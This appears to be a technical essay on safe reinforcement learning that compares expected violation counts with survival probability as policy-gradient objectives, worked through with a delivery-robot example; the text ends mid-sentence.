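# Survival probability and expected cumulative reward as policy gradient objectives for safety

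## Policy gradients, safety costs and survival probability

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Policy gradient methods do this by estimating how small changes to the agent's parameters would affect the average reward, then adjusting the parameters in the direction that increases it. A reward for completing a task doesn't measure harm done along the way, so engineers who train robots or vehicles often add a safety requirement. They can set a maximum average number of safety violations per run, or a minimum probability that a run has none.

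A real accident shows where these two requirements differ. In September 2023, a Starship Technologies food delivery robot reversed into a parking attendant at Arizona State University and knocked her down. It drove a few feet away, then reversed toward her again while she was still on the ground, according to the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024). Her lawsuit alleges a spinal fracture among other injuries, as KYMA reported in *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

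Suppose that both reversals made contact. Someone adding up injuries would probably consider that run twice as bad as a run with one collision. Someone who had asked for a delivery in which the robot hits nobody could say that the run failed at the first collision, whatever happened afterwards. Both views are reasonable. The same choice arises for any agent trained with reinforcement learning, and each view corresponds to a different quantity that training can optimise.

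### States, actions, rewards and violations

At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything that affects what happens next. For a delivery robot, the state would include its position and speed and the positions of the people around it. The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as a command to the wheels, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. A system like this, in which the probability depends only on the current state and action, is called a Markov decision process.

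The agent chooses its actions according to a policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The adjustable parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. The policy is random so that the agent tries different actions and so that the action probabilities can be differentiated with respect to $\theta$.

An episode, or trajectory, is one run of the agent from step $0$ to a final time $T$:

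$$\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T).$$

Each step brings a reward $r_t=r(s_t,a_t)$, such as a point for every metre of progress toward the customer. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, $G=\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$. Many formulations multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. If designers also discount violations, with $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. With a fixed final time, the sum is finite without a discount, and setting $\gamma=1$ keeps the algebra short.

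The safe set $\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of states that the designers declare acceptable. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk. Their safe set required the robot's base to stay at least 0.67 metres above the ground, limited its tilt, and required its centre of pressure to stay within the area that its feet support. A violation is a time step at which the state lies outside the safe set. The indicator $c_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise.

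This definition is crude. It ignores severity, so a brush against someone's coat and a broken spine both score 1 if both lie outside the set. It also counts time steps rather than accidents, so duration matters. The humanoid's policy chose an action 50 times a second, so half a second below the height limit would count as 25 violations, though an onlooker would see one stumble.

### Deriving the policy gradient

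Leave safety aside for a moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return $J(\theta)=\mathbb E[G]$, the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The probability of a particular episode is a product of the chances of everything that happened in it:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

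where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The expected return is then $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$, with an integral in place of the sum if states or actions are continuous.

A change in $\theta$ leaves the return of any given episode alone. What it alters is how often that episode occurs, so

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_\tau G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau).$$

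This expression is awkward to use. It is no longer an average over episodes, so nobody can estimate it simply by running the agent and averaging, and it seems to require the derivative of a product that includes the unknown behaviour of the world. The log-derivative trick removes both difficulties. By the chain rule $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, and therefore $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting this gives

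$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

which is an average again. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, and in that sum only the policy terms contain $\theta$. The terms for the starting state and for the transitions have zero gradient and vanish, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[G(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

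*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the identity to Ronald Williams, whose 1992 paper also named the resulting method REINFORCE. The engineer runs the agent for a batch of episodes, computes the quantity in brackets for each one, and averages the results. The engineer doesn't need a model of the pavement or the pedestrians.

The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, called the score of the action, points in the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The formula weights this vector by the return, so actions from high-return episodes become more likely and the others less likely.

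A one-step example makes the formula easy to check. A robot behind a pedestrian either waits, with probability $p$, or reverses. A single parameter $\theta$ sets $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so the score is $1-p$ for waiting and $-p$ for reversing. Suppose $p=0.8$, waiting earns a reward of 100, and reversing earns 99. Differentiating the expected reward directly gives $p(1-p)(100-99)=0.16$. The policy gradient formula gives $0.8\times(0.2\times100)+0.2\times(-0.8\times99)=16-15.84$, which is also 0.16.

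The derivation so far doesn't rely on $G$ being a sum. Mestres and colleagues prove the same formula for any bounded function of the whole episode, if the policy's log-probabilities are continuously differentiable in the parameters and the scores are bounded near each parameter setting.

### Reward-to-go and baselines

In the formula above, every action's score carries the full return, including rewards that the agent had already collected before it acted. That seems wrong, since braking at step 50 cannot change what happened at step 10. Textbooks and lectures usually dispose of the earlier rewards with an appeal to causality. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, spells out the identity behind that appeal. In any state, the average score over the policy's own choice of action is zero:

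$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The action probabilities must add up to one, so a change in $\theta$ that raises some of them has to lower others by the same total. Now take a reward $r_k$ from a step $k$ before $t$. By the time the agent chooses $a_t$, that reward is a fixed number. A fixed number times something that averages zero also averages zero, and so the product of $r_k$ and the score at step $t$ contributes nothing to the expected gradient. Removing all such terms leaves

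$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R_t\Big],\qquad R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k.$$

$R_t$ is the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode, so the policy gradient weights each action only by the rewards that follow it.

Siboni also derives this result without past rewards ever appearing. Because the return is a sum, one can differentiate the expected value of each reward separately. The reward at step $k$ depends only on the part of the episode up to step $k$, and the probability of that part does not involve later actions. Grouping the terms by action then pairs each score with the rewards from its own step onward. This derivation makes clear that the result relies on the additive form of the return.

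Past rewards can be dropped because their contribution to the gradient averages to zero. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline $b_t$, a quantity that does not depend on the current action $a_t$, replaces $R_t$ by $R_t-b_t$ and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the proof by Mestres and colleagues, $b_t$ may depend on the entire history of the episode up to the choice of $a_t$, including the current state.

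Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. In the one-step example the true gradient is 0.16, but a single sampled episode yields either $+20$ or $-79.2$, so an accurate estimate requires averaging over very many episodes. If we subtract the expected reward, 99.8, as a baseline, a sample yields 0.04 when the robot waits and 0.64 when it reverses. The average is still 0.16, and both samples have the right sign.

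The usual baseline in longer tasks is the value function, the expected return from the current state onward, which a second neural network learns during training. This network can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, studied agents learning to move simulated bodies and found that the learned value functions differed from the true ones by about 50 per cent. With commonly used batch sizes, the learned baseline reduced the variance of the gradient only a little. Still, agents trained without any baseline earned almost an order of magnitude less reward.

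These results concern the exact gradient, but standard implementations leave out one of its factors. With a discount $\gamma$, the term for step $t$ should be multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which is about 0.37 at step 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. Mestres and colleagues also leave this factor out in their robot experiments, and they list the omission among the sources of bias in their estimates.

### Two measures of safety

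With the indicators $c_t$ in hand, the two answers to the question about the delivery robot become two formulas. The expected number of violations adds the indicators up:

$$C(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t\Big].$$

Survival probability multiplies their complements:

$$S(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T}(1-c_t)\Big]=\mathbb P\big(s_t\in\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}\text{ for every }t\text{ from }0\text{ to }T\big).$$

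Each factor $1-c_t$ is 1 at a safe step and 0 at a violation, so the product is 1 for an episode with no violations and 0 for every other episode. Its average over episodes is the fraction with no violations. If each collision lasts one time step, the robot's run with two collisions adds 2 to the violation count and a run with one collision adds 1, but both contribute 0 to survival probability.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

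A robot that never leaves the depot has a perfect safety record, so nobody optimises either quantity alone. The common approach is to maximise the return subject to a limit on one of them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out both versions among seven that researchers use. An expected-cost constraint caps the average total cost of violations per episode at some budget $d$:

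$$\max_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le d.$$

This is the simplest form of a constrained Markov decision process, in which every violation has a cost of 1. In the general form, the cost can vary with the state and action, so a designer can assign a higher cost to a hard impact than to a light one.

A survival constraint sets a floor under the probability of a clean episode:

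$$\max_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\theta)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of episodes that may fail. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy that meets this condition $(1-\delta)$-safe. The literature calls the limit a probabilistic constraint or a joint chance constraint. "Joint" means that one probability covers all the time steps together. The distinction matters in long episodes: if every step were safe with probability 0.999, independently of the rest, an episode of 500 steps would be clean only about 61 per cent of the time.

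Chen and colleagues object that the expected-cost constraint can tolerate violations in every episode, provided the total stays within the budget. They argue that even one collision is unacceptable in autonomous driving. The survival constraint, however, does not limit how much further harm the agent does in episodes that fail.

Gradient methods work most easily on a single objective without side conditions. The standard device is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a weight $\lambda\ge0$, the multiplier:

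$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\lambda\big(C(\theta)-d\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\theta\; J(\theta)+\lambda\big(S(\theta)-(1-\delta)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ expresses safety in units of reward. With $\lambda=50$, the expected-cost version subtracts 50 points for each time step with a violation. In the survival version, the same $\lambda$ makes raising the probability of a violation-free episode from 0.98 to 0.99 worth half a point of expected return. A larger $\lambda$ gives safety more weight relative to the task. Chen and colleagues caution that, in general, no fixed value is guaranteed to give the same solution as the constrained problem.

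For a fixed $\lambda$, the constants $d$ and $1-\delta$ do not affect the gradient, so each training step needs only $\nabla J$ and the gradient of the safety term. The expected cost $C$, like $J$, is an expectation of a sum, so the weighted cost can be folded into the reward as $r_t-\lambda c_t$, and the ordinary policy gradient still applies, including reward-to-go and baselines. Wachi and colleagues cite this shared structure as one reason the expected-cost formulation is popular. Survival probability is the expectation of a product, which does not generally split into rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and its gradient is different. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers may have normally settled for cumulative limits because they lacked a ready formula for that gradient.

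## The gradients of expected reward and of survival probability

In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) published what they believe is the first explicit formula for the gradient of survival probability. Earlier methods had either approximated the gradient or replaced the survival constraint with a stricter one that was easier to differentiate.

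The formula follows quickly from the policy gradient for a general function of the episode. Let

$$Z=\prod_{t=0}^{T}(1-c_t)$$

be the survival indicator, which is 1 for a clean episode and 0 for any other, so that $S(\theta)=\mathbb E[Z]$. Since $Z$ is a bounded function of the whole episode, it can take the place of the return $G$:

$$\nabla_\theta S(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[Z\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

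The sum stops at $T-1$ because the agent chooses $a_T$ after reaching the last state that counts, so that action can't affect survival and its score averages to zero.

The gradient of survival probability can be estimated by running episodes. If an episode stays safe throughout, its estimate is the sum of the scores of all its actions; otherwise, its estimate is zero. Averaging these estimates over many episodes approximates the gradient. In a longer paper the following year, Chen and colleagues named this method SPG-REINFORCE, with SPG short for "safe policy gradient".

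The corresponding formula for the expected number of violations weights each action only by the violations that come after it:

$$-\nabla_\theta C(\theta)=-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}c_k\Big].$$

In the survival formula, the indicators from before the action are still there.

### How the past enters the formula

The proof that Chen and colleagues gave in 2022 takes a longer route, which shows where those earlier indicators come from. Let $v_t(s)$ be the probability that steps $t+1$ to $T$ are all safe, given that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. The agent picks an action and the world moves to a new state. That state has to be safe, and the agent then has to stay safe from there:

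$$v_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf 1[s'\in\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}]\,v_{t+1}(s').$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At the final step nothing can go wrong any more, so $v_T=1$.

The parameters $\theta$ affect the right-hand side in two ways: through the policy at step $t$, and through $v_{t+1}$, which depends on the policy at later steps. The product rule gives one term for each, and the log-derivative trick turns the first into an average over episodes:

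$$\nabla_\theta v_t(s_t)=\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1-c_k)\,\Big|\,s_t\Big]+\mathbb E\big[(1-c_{t+1})\,\nabla_\theta v_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\,\big|\,s_t\big].$$

From a safe state at $t=0$, the first term is the score of $a_0$ times the safe indicators from step 1 onward. The second term contains $\nabla v_1$. Expanding it with the same equation produces the score of $a_1$ times the indicators from step 2 onward, and the factor $1-c_1$ in front supplies the indicator for step 1. Each further expansion works the same way. The score of $a_t$ comes with the indicators for the steps after $t$, and the factors accumulated in front supply the remaining indicators, so every score is multiplied by the full product $Z$.

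For a sum of rewards, the recursion is $V_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_{t+1}(s')\big]$, where $V_t(s)$ is the expected reward from step $t$ onward. When we differentiate it, no reward multiplies $\nabla V_{t+1}$, because $r(s,a)$ is added to the later value. Earlier rewards therefore do not multiply the scores $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ of later steps.

### Safe so far, and safe from here on

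The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues splits the product at the moment of the action. Write $Z_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-c_k)$ for the part up to step $t$, which is 1 if the episode has been safe so far. Write $Q_t(s_t,a_t)$ for the probability that all the remaining steps are safe, given the current state and action. When the agent has just chosen $a_t$, the average of $Z$ over everything that might still happen is $Z_t\,Q_t(s_t,a_t)$. Substituting this average for $Z$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

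$$\nabla_\theta S(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}Z_t\,Q_t(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

They call this form SPG-Actor-Critic. In actor-critic methods, a learned estimate of future outcomes (the critic) helps to train the policy (the actor). Here the critic estimates $Q_t$, which makes it a safety critic. A gradient estimate that uses this critic can be less noisy, because it replaces the random outcome of a single run with a probability.

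This form also makes it easier to see why earlier terms drop out of a sum and stay in a product. Earlier rewards drop out because each is a fixed number by the time the agent chooses $a_t$, and the score averages to zero. The factor $Z_t$ is also a fixed number by then. But $Z_t$ multiplies $Q_t$, and $Q_t$ depends on the action. Averaging over the agent's choice in state $s_t$ gives

$$Z_t\sum_a Q_t(s_t,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t),$$

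which in general isn't zero unless $Z_t$ is.

Chen and colleagues describe the contrast by saying that, for survival, an action "is concerned with the whole episode". This is correct, but the steps before an action determine only whether a comparison between, say, braking and accelerating contributes to the gradient. They can't favor either action, because $Z_t$ is the same for both. Training therefore doesn't credit an action for the safe steps that came before it, although the quotation could suggest otherwise.

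### A robot at two driveways

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross two driveways. At each one it either waits for a gap, which is safe, or crosses at once, which ends in a collision half the time. The robot continues after a collision, and it crosses at once with probability $q_1=0.8$ at the first driveway and $q_2=0.4$ at the second, regardless of what happened at the first.

The hazards are $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ at the first driveway and $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ at the second. The expected number of violations is therefore 0.6, and survival probability is

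$$S=(1-0.5q_1)(1-0.5q_2)=0.6\times0.8=0.48.$$

Both safety objectives should rise when the robot becomes more careful. Minus the expected number of violations is $-0.5q_1-0.5q_2$, so its derivative is $-0.5$ with respect to each probability. The derivatives of survival are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial q_1}=-0.5\times0.8=-0.40,\qquad\frac{\partial S}{\partial q_2}=-0.5\times0.6=-0.30.$$

The formula with scores gives the same result. If $q_2$ itself is the parameter, the score is $1/0.4=2.5$ when the robot crosses the second driveway at once and $-1/0.6\approx-1.67$ when it waits. Clean episodes in which it crosses at once make up $0.6\times0.4\times0.5=0.12$ of all episodes, and clean episodes in which it waits make up $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. The expected value of $Z$ times the score is $0.12\times2.5-0.36\times1.67$, or $-0.30$.

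The gap between $-0.5$ and $-0.30$ comes from the 40 per cent of episodes in which the robot has already had a collision before it reaches the second driveway. These episodes contribute $-0.20$ to the derivative of the violation count but nothing to the derivative of survival probability, because an episode that already contains a collision can't become collision-free. The other 60 per cent contribute $-0.30$, which counts under both objectives.

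For $q_1$, the missing 0.10 is due to collisions at the second driveway. In a fifth of episodes, the robot will have a collision there whatever it does at the first driveway. Care at the first driveway prevents a collision in some of these episodes, but they still include the one at the second.

Heavier traffic makes both effects larger. Suppose that at a busy driveway waiting ends in a collision half the time and crossing at once always does. Crossing at once rather than waiting still adds 0.5 to the probability of a collision, but a robot that crosses at once with probability 0.8 now faces a hazard of 0.9. The table compares the original case with one where the first driveway is busy and one where the second driveway is busy and the robot is also more impatient there, with $q_2=0.8$.

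| Case | Hazards | Survival | $\partial S/\partial q_1$ | $\partial S/\partial q_2$ | Derivative of minus expected violations, for each $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.5 |
| First driveway busy | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.08 | −0.40 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Second driveway busy, $q_2=0.8$ | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.5 |

When the first driveway is busy, nine in ten episodes have already failed by the time the robot reaches the second, so the survival value of waiting there falls to $-0.05$. When the second driveway is busy instead, caution at the first loses most of its survival value. Near-certain failure at one driveway has almost the same effect on the value of caution at the other, whichever comes first. Under the violation count, preventing a collision at one driveway has the same value however dangerous the other is.

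Early caution loses value when a later failure is likely, which I think is the stranger of the two effects. A robot that will probably hit someone at the end of its route can raise its survival probability only slightly by being careful at the start.

 That holds even though the people at the first driveway are just as exposed as before.

The effect becomes severe over long episodes. With 500 independent steps, each with a hazard of 0.01, survival probability is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. Lowering the hazard at one step by a small amount reduces the expected number of violations by that same amount, but raises survival probability by less than a hundredth as much. This holds for all 500 steps, so a policy that fails often has a small survival gradient at every step.

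*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses a less drastic product. It gives every step a continuation probability between 0 and 1, which designers can make lower for worse violations, and multiplies the reward by the running product of these probabilities. A step with a continuation probability of 0.5 halves the weight of everything after it, where strict survival would reduce that weight to zero. This product also applies to the task reward, whereas the product in the objective of Chen and colleagues applies only to the safety term. Under their objective, the agent still collects reward for finishing the delivery after a violation, and training then responds only to that reward.

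### The gradient of log survival

Dividing the survival gradient by survival probability gives the gradient of its logarithm, by the same chain rule as in the log-derivative trick. Since $Z$ is either 0 or 1, dividing an average of $Z$ times something by the probability that $Z=1$ gives the average over clean episodes alone:

$$\nabla_\theta\log S(\theta)=\frac{\nabla_\theta S(\theta)}{S(\theta)}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Big|\,Z=1\Big].$$

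The gradient of the log survival probability is the summed score, averaged over the episodes that the agent survives. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity, with success in place of survival, for tasks in which a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, such as mathematics problems given to a language model.

With ordinary traffic at the driveways, the robot crosses the first driveway at once in 80 per cent of all episodes, but in only two thirds of the clean ones. The scores for $q_1$ are 1.25 for crossing at once and $-5$ for waiting. Their average over clean episodes is $\tfrac23\times1.25-\tfrac13\times5\approx-0.83$, which equals $-0.40/0.48$. The gradient lowers $q_1$ because the robot crosses at once less often in clean episodes than in episodes overall.

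The identity also explains why policies that fail often have small gradients, since the survival gradient equals the survival probability times the average summed score of the surviving episodes. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses this decomposition for a model whose attempt can end in success, a fallback response or an error. If the average scores are bounded, the gradient of the expected reward vanishes as one outcome becomes certain. For the robot, this means a policy that almost always collides has a survival gradient close to zero, however clearly its rare collision-free episodes differ from the rest. The paper proves that an objective containing logarithms of the outcome probabilities can avoid this problem, under a further condition on the scores.

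The logarithm also turns the product back into a sum. If $h_t$ is the hazard at step $t$, then

$$\log S=\sum_{t}\log(1-h_t).$$

At the driveways, each hazard depends on only one probability, so the sum separates completely and the state of one driveway no longer affects the value of care at the other. With ordinary traffic, the derivatives of log survival are $-0.5/0.6\approx-0.83$ for $q_1$ and $-0.5/0.8\approx-0.63$ for $q_2$. If the first driveway is busy, the derivative for $q_1$ becomes $-0.5/0.1=-5$, while the derivative for $q_2$ stays at $-0.63$.

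Taking the logarithm of the survival probability $S$ divides its gradient by $S$, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction. With a busy first driveway, the two derivatives of survival are $-0.40$ and $-0.05$, a ratio of eight to one, and the derivatives of log survival have the same ratio. Both versions therefore direct most of the improvement to the busy driveway, while the violation count treats the two driveways equally. The change in length matters once the objective includes a reward term, because a multiplier $\lambda$ on log survival acts like a multiplier of $\lambda/S$ on survival, which gives safety the most weight when survival is least likely.

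For small hazards, $\log(1-h)$ is close to $-h$. In the episode with 500 independent steps, the derivative of log survival with respect to each hazard is about $-1.01$, while the derivative of the negative expected number of violations is $-1$. The two gradients are nearly equal, even though more than 99 per cent of episodes fail.

That agreement depends on the steps being independent, which is rare in real tasks. A robot that swerves at one step is in a different place at the next, so an early action changes many later hazards, and each of those terms in the sum depends on more than one action. Violations also tend to come in runs, as when the walking robot stumbles. Every violation in a run adds to the violation count, but only the first enters the hazards, because a hazard is the probability of a violation given that none has occurred yet.

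Tasks that vary in difficulty bring in another choice. Suppose half of all deliveries follow an easy route with a survival probability of 0.9, and half follow a hard one with 0.1. Overall survival is 0.5, and taking its logarithm multiplies the gradients of both routes by two. Taking the logarithm for each route first and then averaging divides one gradient by 0.9 and the other by 0.1, which gives the hard route nine times as much relative weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* takes logarithms problem by problem in this way, so that training puts more weight on problems that the model rarely solves. The paper relates the two objectives through the series

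$$\log p=-(1-p)-\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\cdots,$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Maximising the plain success probability keeps only the first term. For a policy that survives 99 per cent of the time the rest hardly matter, but at 10 per cent they dominate.

### Survival as an ordinary expected return

It is tempting to conclude that survival probability lies outside ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises expected sums. A small addition to the state brings it back in. Let the failure flag $f_t$ be 0 until the first violation and 1 from then on:

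$$f_0=c_0,\qquad f_{t+1}=\max(f_t,\,c_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the agent receives no reward during the episode and a reward of $1-f_T$ at the end. The return is then 1 for an episode without failure and 0 for any other, so the expected return equals the survival probability $S$.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, use this construction with the values reversed, so their flag is 1 while the episode is safe. They needed the flag for dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step to find the best action in every state. This method requires the state to contain everything that affects what is still to come, but without the flag, the final payoff depends on the entire trajectory. Adding the flag to the state solves this with one extra bit. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal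 Control*, point out that the extra bit is unnecessary if the system can never leave the unsafe state. For example, a crashed aircraft stays crashed, so its last state already shows that the flight failed.

Both forms of the survival gradient are standard policy gradient formulas in this enlarged state. The only reward arrives at the end, so the reward-to-go is $1-f_T=Z$ at every step, and weighting each score by it gives SPG-REINFORCE. The expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q_t(s,a)$ if the flag is 0 and zero if it is 1, which equals $Z_t\,Q_t(s,a)$, the weight in SPG-Actor-Critic. This is consistent with the rule that past rewards drop out, because there are no past rewards and the flag records the past factors in $Z_t$ as part of the current state.

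Both safety objectives are therefore expected returns, but with different rewards. The violation count penalizes every violation, so the state doesn't have to record past ones. The survival objective gives a single reward at the end if no violation has occurred, so the state has to record whether one has.

The training program can keep the flag without showing it to the policy, as in the driveway example, where the robot used the same $q_2$ whether or not it had already hit someone. If the policy can see the flag, $q_2$ splits into two probabilities, one for each situation. With ordinary traffic, the derivative of minus the expected violations is $-0.30$ for the probability used before a collision and $-0.20$ for the one used after. The derivative of survival probability is $-0.30$ before a collision and exactly zero after, so a robot whose policy sees the flag can become careless after a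 collision without lowering its survival probability.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, extend the single-bit failure flag to a budget. Their constraint limits the probability that the total discounted cost of an episode exceeds a threshold. During each run, their algorithm subtracts costs from the remaining budget, rounds it conservatively, and marks an exhausted budget with $-1$. The policy receives the state, the remaining budget and the time. The gradient of the violation probability again comes from multiplying scores by an indicator for the whole run. If the budget is zero and every violation costs 1, the remaining budget has only two possible values and works like the failure flag.

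### What failed episodes contribute

In both papers, Chen and colleagues warn that SPG-REINFORCE updates the policy only when every step of the episode is safe. This is true of the estimate as they write it, since $Z=0$ makes the whole sum zero. The method can still train a policy. In 2022 they tested it on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal in a square field with five round obstacles, and with a multiplier of 6 the agent learned a safe path within 40,000 episodes. Across multipliers from 0.5 to 14, larger values gave safer behaviour and less reward, and the slowest case needed two million episodes.

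Failed episodes still carry information about survival, and a nonzero baseline lets the gradient estimate use it. Mestres and colleagues show that the formula of Chen and colleagues is the special case of their own general gradient with a baseline of zero. With any other baseline $b_t$, the weight on a score is $Z-b_t$, which equals $-b_t$ in a failed episode.

With the overall survival probability at the driveways, 0.48, as the baseline, each score has a weight of 0.52 in a clean episode and $-0.48$ in a failed one. The derivative with respect to $q_2$ is still $-0.30$, with $-0.156$ from clean episodes and $-0.144$ from failed ones.

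A baseline can even reverse the original pattern, so that only failed episodes update the policy. Since $b_t$ may depend on the history, it can equal $Z_t$, which is 1 while the episode is safe and 0 afterwards. In a clean episode, every weight is then $1-1=0$. In a failed episode, the weight is $-1$ for each action before the first violation and 0 for each action after it. For $q_2$, the relevant episodes are those in which the robot gets past the first driveway and has a collision at the second. They make up 0.12 of all episodes, and the robot crossed at once in all of them, which gives $0.12\times(-1)\times2.5=-0.30$, as before.

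Actions after the first violation contribute nothing on average to the gradient of survival probability, whatever the baseline. The constant baseline of 0.48 gives their scores a weight of $-0.48$, but these terms average to zero over many episodes and only add noise. Setting the baseline to zero once the flag is up removes these terms.

A baseline cannot enlarge the expected gradient either. If nearly every episode fails, the baseline $Z_t$ puts a weight of $-1$ on almost every action before a violation, good and bad alike, so the scores nearly cancel. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also uses a baseline that gives failed attempts a negative weight, but it skips the update for any problem on which every attempt in the batch failed, and skipping it worked better in its experiments. Mestres and colleagues report that the survival constraint tended to stall learning on their robots,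 possibly because its signal is sparse, and they trained with a cumulative cost instead.

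## Choosing between a violation budget and a survival probability

Mestres and colleagues trained on cumulative cost when the aim was survival. This substitution is sometimes harmless and sometimes produces a robot that behaves quite differently from one trained for survival, depending on how the harm accumulates. If a second violation does about as much further damage as the first, the agent is in effect using up a budget, and an expected-cost constraint is suitable. If only the first violation matters, a survival constraint is the better match.

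Schmid and colleagues (2026) give an example of each kind. A building at 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer day is mildly uncomfortable. The cooling system can bring the temperature back down, and each additional warm hour adds about as much discomfort as the last. A plane crash is irreversible, and safe flights on other days don't make up for it.

Whether a budget on average energy use is suitable depends on whether low use on one trip can offset high use on another. It can for a delivery company's electricity bill, so only the average per trip matters. But a robot that empties its battery on one trip is stranded, however little it used on others. Similarly, a radiation dose limit has to hold for each worker, not for the average worker. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expected-cost constraint doesn't ensure that individual episodes stay within a limit.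 Lu and Yi's limit on the probability of exceeding the budget fits the battery and radiation cases better. It amounts to a survival constraint in which the only fatal event is running out of budget.

The main objection to expected cost is that a policy can meet its limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs, as *SteinGate* (2026) describes. With a budget of 0.05 collisions per delivery, a robot could hit people 50 times in one delivery out of a thousand, provided it hit nobody in the rest.

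Expected cost, by contrast, keeps penalising violations after the first and can reflect their severity. It may also train better where every step costs something. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of limit on simulated robots that had to reach a target while using little energy. Limits on the expected total worked much better than limits on every episode or on the average of the worst episodes. Those stricter limits made the agents so cautious that some rarely reached the target.

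Neither a violation budget nor a survival probability clearly fits collisions with pedestrians on its own. The first collision is serious enough that clean deliveries elsewhere can't offset it, but a second one still injures somebody. A designer can impose both a floor on survival probability and a cap on expected cost, and the theory of Mestres and colleagues extends to several constraints. This seems the most sensible choice for harm of this kind, though it requires a second multiplier or some other way to enforce the second limit.

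### How far apart the two quantities can be

Let $N=\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t$ be the number of violations in an episode. It lies between 0 and $T+1$, so

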